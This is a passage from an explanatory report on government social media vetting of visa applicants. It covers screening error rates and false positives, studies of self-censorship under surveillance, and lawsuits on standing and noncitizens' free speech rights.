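These percentages are out of date. Large language models handle slang, dialect, sarcasm and foreign languages far better than the tools of the 2010s did, so it would be misleading to judge a system that DHS might buy in 2026 by the old scores. Errors are still likely to be more common in languages with little written text to learn from. The Danish example remains relevant because it shows that a program can be confident and wrong, so an agency that sends officers only high-confidence flags can still send them nonsense.

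The lasting objections concern facts missing from the post. A model may interpret every word of a threat correctly and still be unable to determine whether the writer is joking, quoting a song or using someone else's account. Defining a national security indicator also remains a problem. According to The Daily Beast, USCIS had no guidelines in 2017 on which posts amounted to one.

People have the same difficulty. In 2012 a British man tweeted that he was going to "destroy America" and dig up Marilyn Monroe's grave. By "destroy" he meant partying, and the line about the grave was a joke from a television show. DHS agents at Los Angeles airport took him seriously and refused him entry, as Patel and colleagues recount. In 2019, DHS officials turned away a Palestinian student arriving at Harvard because of posts critical of the United States. His friends had written the posts, and he had not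 interacted with them, according to the Brennan Center. DHS let him in after a public outcry. Two cases can't show how often officers make such mistakes, but better reading would not have prevented the second, since the officers seem to have understood the posts and held them against the wrong person.

### Why rare threats produce so many false positives

Even a very good reader would face a statistical problem that the 54 technology experts raised against ICE's plan in 2017. The problem depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the people screened. Suppose 15 million people apply for visas in a year and 150 of them, or one in 100,000, are real threats. The 150 and the error rates below are assumptions for illustration.

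A screening program's sensitivity is the share of real threats it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it does not flag. With both at 80 percent, the program catches 120 of the 150 threats. It also flags 20 percent of the other 14,999,850 people, or about 3 million false positives. The table compares this with a far better program.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged per threat caught |
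|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 120 | 30 | about 3 million | about 25,000 |
| 99 percent | about 149 | 1 or 2 | about 150,000 | about 1,000 |

Even with this large improvement, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. A single accuracy score would not show this, because a program that labeled all 15 million applicants harmless would be 99.999 percent accurate without finding any threats.

The real base rate may be much lower. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that from 2002 to 2016 one deadly terrorist got in for every 379 million decisions to let a foreigner enter, according to Defense One. At 15 million decisions a year, that would be about one every 25 years. Cato counted only people who went on to kill, so it left out failed plots and attackers whom existing checks had kept out. Its figure is still a reasonable guide to what a new check could add, because existing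 checks had missed the people it counted.

The government can fairly reply that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. Cutting 15 million applicants to 150,000 would help an agency with limited staff. At USCIS's 2016 cost of $48.70 a case, manual review of 150,000 flags would cost about $7 million, compared with $146 million for 3 million flags and $730 million for reading everyone's posts. A reviewer can quickly dismiss an account that belongs to someone else, and can ask an applicant what a post meant.

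Review still leaves some errors. Suppose the reviewers are also right 99 percent of the time. They would stop 147 of the 150 threats and wrongly refuse about 1,500 harmless people, or about ten for every threat. Many governments would accept that if the 147 were all planning murder. But at Cato's rate, the same process would refuse nearly 40,000 harmless people for each killer it stopped. The results would be worse if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes as the software, as they might with an ambiguous joke, or if they trusted a flag because it came from a computer.

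Reviewers also can't find a threat that the software never flagged. Clearing someone who has been flagged takes time, and the delay matters more for a visa than for some other uses of automated screening. The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016) compares the screening with credit card fraud detection, where the company can settle a false alarm by calling the customer. A student whose visa is held up while an officer investigates a post may miss the start of term, even if the officer decides that the post was a joke.

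## Surveys, experiments and court records on self-censorship

A student who knows that a joke could delay a visa may decide not to post it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech or association because they fear official consequences. In 2019 Patel and colleagues, including Levinson-Waldman, predicted that social media monitoring would make visa applicants and their relatives and friends censor themselves. Many of those relatives and friends are US citizens, whose right to criticize the government nobody disputes.

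### How officials can deter posts they never read

Someone deciding whether to post weighs a small benefit against a small chance of a large loss. Suppose a graduate student sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that an officer will see a post and object to it. If the post would please a few friends and an objection would end the student's degree, keeping quiet is sensible. The student would make the same choice even if no officer ever looked, because it depends on what the student expects officers to do.

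Vague criteria make the risk seem larger, because people can't tell which posts are safe. In its 2025 cable, the State Department told officers to look for "hostility" toward American culture or government, which an officer could find in a call for violence or in a complaint about gun laws. USCIS used similarly vague language on April 9, 2025, when it announced that it would count social media support for "antisemitic activity" against people applying for green cards and many other benefits.

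The Brennan Center's *How DHS's New Social Media Vetting Policies Threaten Free Speech*, which first appeared at Just Security, examines the USCIS notice phrase by phrase. Federal law defines "terrorist activity", and the Supreme Court has read the ban on supporting terrorist groups to cover only speech directed to or coordinated with those groups. No law defines "antisemitic activity", and USCIS did not explain whether "social media content" includes a like, a repost or a photograph in which someone else has tagged the applicant. USCIS singled out people affiliated with "educational institutions linked to antisemitic activity" but did not list the institutions, so students could not know whether they attended one.

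The Center called fighting antisemitism a worthy goal but objected to the drafting. Its objection is strongest for speech that the definition may or may not cover, such as criticism of Israel. It is weaker for praise of a massacre, because the speaker can see the danger without a definition.

The same vagueness gives relatives a reason to keep quiet. The Center warned that an officer might treat a husband's post approving of a protest as evidence of his immigrant wife's views. That example was hypothetical, but DHS had already turned away the Harvard-bound Palestinian student in 2019 over his friends' posts.

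Announcing that software will read applicants' posts could make them more reluctant to post. When only a few officers were reading, an applicant could expect to go unnoticed. Applicants can't expect that under programs such as Catch and Revoke, because officials say the software searches tens of thousands of accounts. The software can frighten people even if it works badly, and an error-prone program might frighten them more, since it could flag a harmless post. These are predictions about how people would respond to a risk, and they need to be checked against evidence of what people do.

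### What the experiments and surveys measured

Patel and colleagues relied on general research into how internet users react to government surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of about 250 participants that the National Security Agency (NSA) monitors the internet. She then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it. The reminder made many of those who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to comment. Patel and colleagues noted that even people who said they had nothing to hide were highly likely to censor themselves.

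Because only some participants saw the reminder, Stoycheff could attribute the difference to it, which would not be possible with an ordinary survey. But participants were reacting to an invented post, and they had little to fear from the NSA. *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2018), by Stoycheff and colleagues, found that awareness or fear of online surveillance had a substantial chilling effect among American Muslims as well as in broader samples of American internet users. American Muslims are somewhat closer to the people DHS vets because its early vetting pilots focused largely on Muslims, though these were refugees and visa applicants rather than people settled in the United States.

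In a 2017 survey, Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. Sixty-two percent said they would be somewhat or much less likely to touch on certain topics if the government were watching, and 78 percent agreed that they would be more cautious about what they said online. Penney also found signs that people would hold back when someone else in their online network faced legal action, which supports the prediction about friends and relatives. However, all of these answers are stated intentions, and a question about being watched may itself prompt people to say they would be careful.

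Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured behavior by comparing Google search volumes before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance became public. Some of their search terms came from a DHS list of words to watch for in the media, including "state of emergency" and "drug war". The study tested reactions to the Snowden disclosures, although Patel and colleagues describe it as measuring how people reacted to learning of the DHS list. In 11 countries, people became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them in trouble with the US government. When Marthews and Tucker expanded the study to 41 countries, they found that such searches fell by about 4 percent.

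The 4 percent figure is far below Penney's 62 percent, partly because the two measure different things. Penney counted everyone who expected to hold back even somewhat, while Marthews and Tucker measured the total volume of searches. People may also overestimate how much they would change their behavior. The 4 percent figure is the better guide to what the general public does after news of surveillance, although some other event in mid-2013 could have contributed to it.

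In November 2013, PEN America, a writers' organization, published a survey that asked writers what they had done in response to the Snowden disclosures. Such reports of past behavior fall between stated intentions and observed behavior as evidence. Twenty-eight percent said they had curtailed their social media activity, and 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. Writers who answer a free-expression group's survey may be unusually alert to surveillance.

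None of these studies followed visa applicants. The effect on applicants could be much larger, since a foreign student can lose a home and a career, while an American who searches for "drug war" risks almost nothing. It could also be smaller in some cases, because people from repressive countries may have been censoring themselves for years before they applied for a U.S. visa.

### What noncitizens say they have stopped doing

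More direct evidence comes from the three labor unions that sued in 2025 over the monitoring of visa holders. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers surveyed their own members. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, members who changed their social media activity most often did so when it involved criticism of the Trump administration. Many also avoided being publicly identified with their union, or took part in fewer rallies and protests. One member declined to report a wage theft claim. The unions' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that noncitizens have deleted posts and whole accounts, and that citizens have self-censored to protect them.

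Unlike the older studies, these responses report actual behavior by people the policy affects, and they support both halves of Levinson-Waldman's prediction. But the unions surveyed their own members, and the most worried members had the most reason to respond, so the survey can't establish how common self-censorship is among visa holders. The government was also arresting students over their activism by then, so a member who stopped posting may have feared those arrests more than the software.

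Researchers who study online platforms gave more detailed accounts in Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over a State Department policy of refusing visas to foreigners the department considers complicit in censoring Americans. Officials had extended the policy to deporting people already in the country, and their targets included the heads of two of the coalition's member organizations.

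The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) recounts that noncitizen members then declined to put their names on the coalition's report about the state of their field. Some asked it to remove them from its website. Others living in the United States skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that officers would not let them back in. Many stopped signing in at the events that went ahead. Emma Briant, a British scholar at Notre Dame, stated that she censored her writing and public speaking. The coalition suspended its events in the United States and planned to split its next summit between two countries, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

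An organization can observe its members' absence from events and reports, so this evidence depends less on what people say about their own motives. But it concerns a policy that had already named and punished people in a small field, and ordinary visa screening may frighten people less.

### Why chilled speech is hard to prove in court

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires showing an injury that the challenged policy caused and that a ruling would probably relieve. People who censor themselves have trouble meeting this test because they chose to stay silent and may have had several reasons.

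Two documentary film organizations sued in December 2019 over the State Department's requirement that visa applicants list their social media handles. Levinson-Waldman was one of their lawyers in the case, Doc Society v. Rubio. Some of the filmmakers they worked with used pseudonyms online to protect themselves and their families from repressive governments. The visa form required them to reveal those pseudonyms to American officials, who may in some circumstances share them with foreign governments. The form therefore revealed who wrote the posts, even though the posts themselves were already public, as defenders of vetting often point out.

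On June 27, 2025, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the organizations had not shown standing. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also represented them, the judges reasoned that the filmmakers might still avoid speaking online or traveling to the United States if the requirement disappeared, because officers could, for instance, still search for their accounts by name. The court did not decide whether the filmmakers had censored themselves or whether the rule violated the First Amendment. It sent the case back so that the organizations could ask to amend their complaint. The institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio* now lists the lawsuit as concluded.

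The technology researchers had evidence on the point on which the filmmakers lost. A member the court calls Member A stated that they would be substantially more likely to resume public association with the coalition if the policy ended. The government barely contested that point and disputed the injury instead. It dismissed the coalition's losses as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning fear supported only by the members' word. It also cited Clapper v. Amnesty International, a 2013 Supreme Court decision in which people who feared surveillance lost because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

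Judge James Boasberg rejected that comparison on July 14, 2026. He wrote that officials had already acted against the heads of two of the coalition's member organizations, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned others doing the same work to "reverse course". The government also argued that members had chosen to withdraw, so the policy had not caused the coalition's losses. Boasberg thought this argument had "some force", but held that the government is responsible for reactions it could predict. His ruling is preliminary and suspends the policy while the case continues.

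Ordinary visa applicants would find the Clapper objection harder to answer, because few can point to a colleague punished under the same rule. The unions now face a version of this problem in UAW v. Department of State. The U.S. government (2026) asked the court to dismiss their suit, arguing that they lacked standing and that immigration law barred the broad order they wanted. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on October 1, 2026 (EFF, 2026). The motion challenged only the court's power to hear the case, so the unions must still prove that the program exists as they describe it, silenced their members and is unlawful.

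### Whether the First Amendment protects noncitizens

The government's broader reply is that visas are a privilege and that it may lawfully exclude foreigners on security grounds. This argument addresses whether the deterrence is acceptable but doesn't rebut the evidence of self-censorship. If anything, people have more reason to watch what they say when officials can easily withdraw their status.

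Legally, the reply is strongest for people still abroad. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Court would not second-guess a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, even though the professors claimed a right to hear him. The government relied on that case against the technology researchers. Boasberg answered that such deference did not settle a challenge to a policy that also applied to noncitizens living in the United States and burdened an American organization's own speech. He added that the policy would probably fail even Mandel's lenient test, because calling research "censorship" does not make it a legitimate reason to exclude someone.

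The main ruling on noncitizens already in the country is AAUP v. Rubio. The American Association of University Professors, where Levinson-Waldman once worked, and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. After a trial with 15 witnesses, Judge William Young held in September 2025 that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as everyone else. He pointed to the First Amendment's text, which says Congress shall make "no law" abridging the freedom of speech.

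Young set the deportation policy aside in a further order on January 22, 2026. He found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had deliberately carried out a policy to "chill protected speech", according to the AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*. His finding makes people's fear of social media vetting more reasonable, because it means officials were willing to punish noncitizens for the kind of speech that vetting can uncover. But the case concerned deportation, so the finding doesn't measure how many people vetting has silenced.

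The government has appealed. Rubio argues that a 1952 immigration law allows the deportation of people whose presence has "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The law generally forbids using this power against people for lawful beliefs or statements, unless the secretary of state personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, ruled in August 2026 that deporting foreign students for their speech was unconstitutional.

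Young's ruling is now before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The court has suspended the part of his order that would have let members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The government filed its latest brief on October 29, 2026. If the First Circuit agrees with Young about noncitizens' rights, the decision could affect USCIS's collection of handles more than the State Department's, because nearly all the people USCIS would ask already live in the United States.
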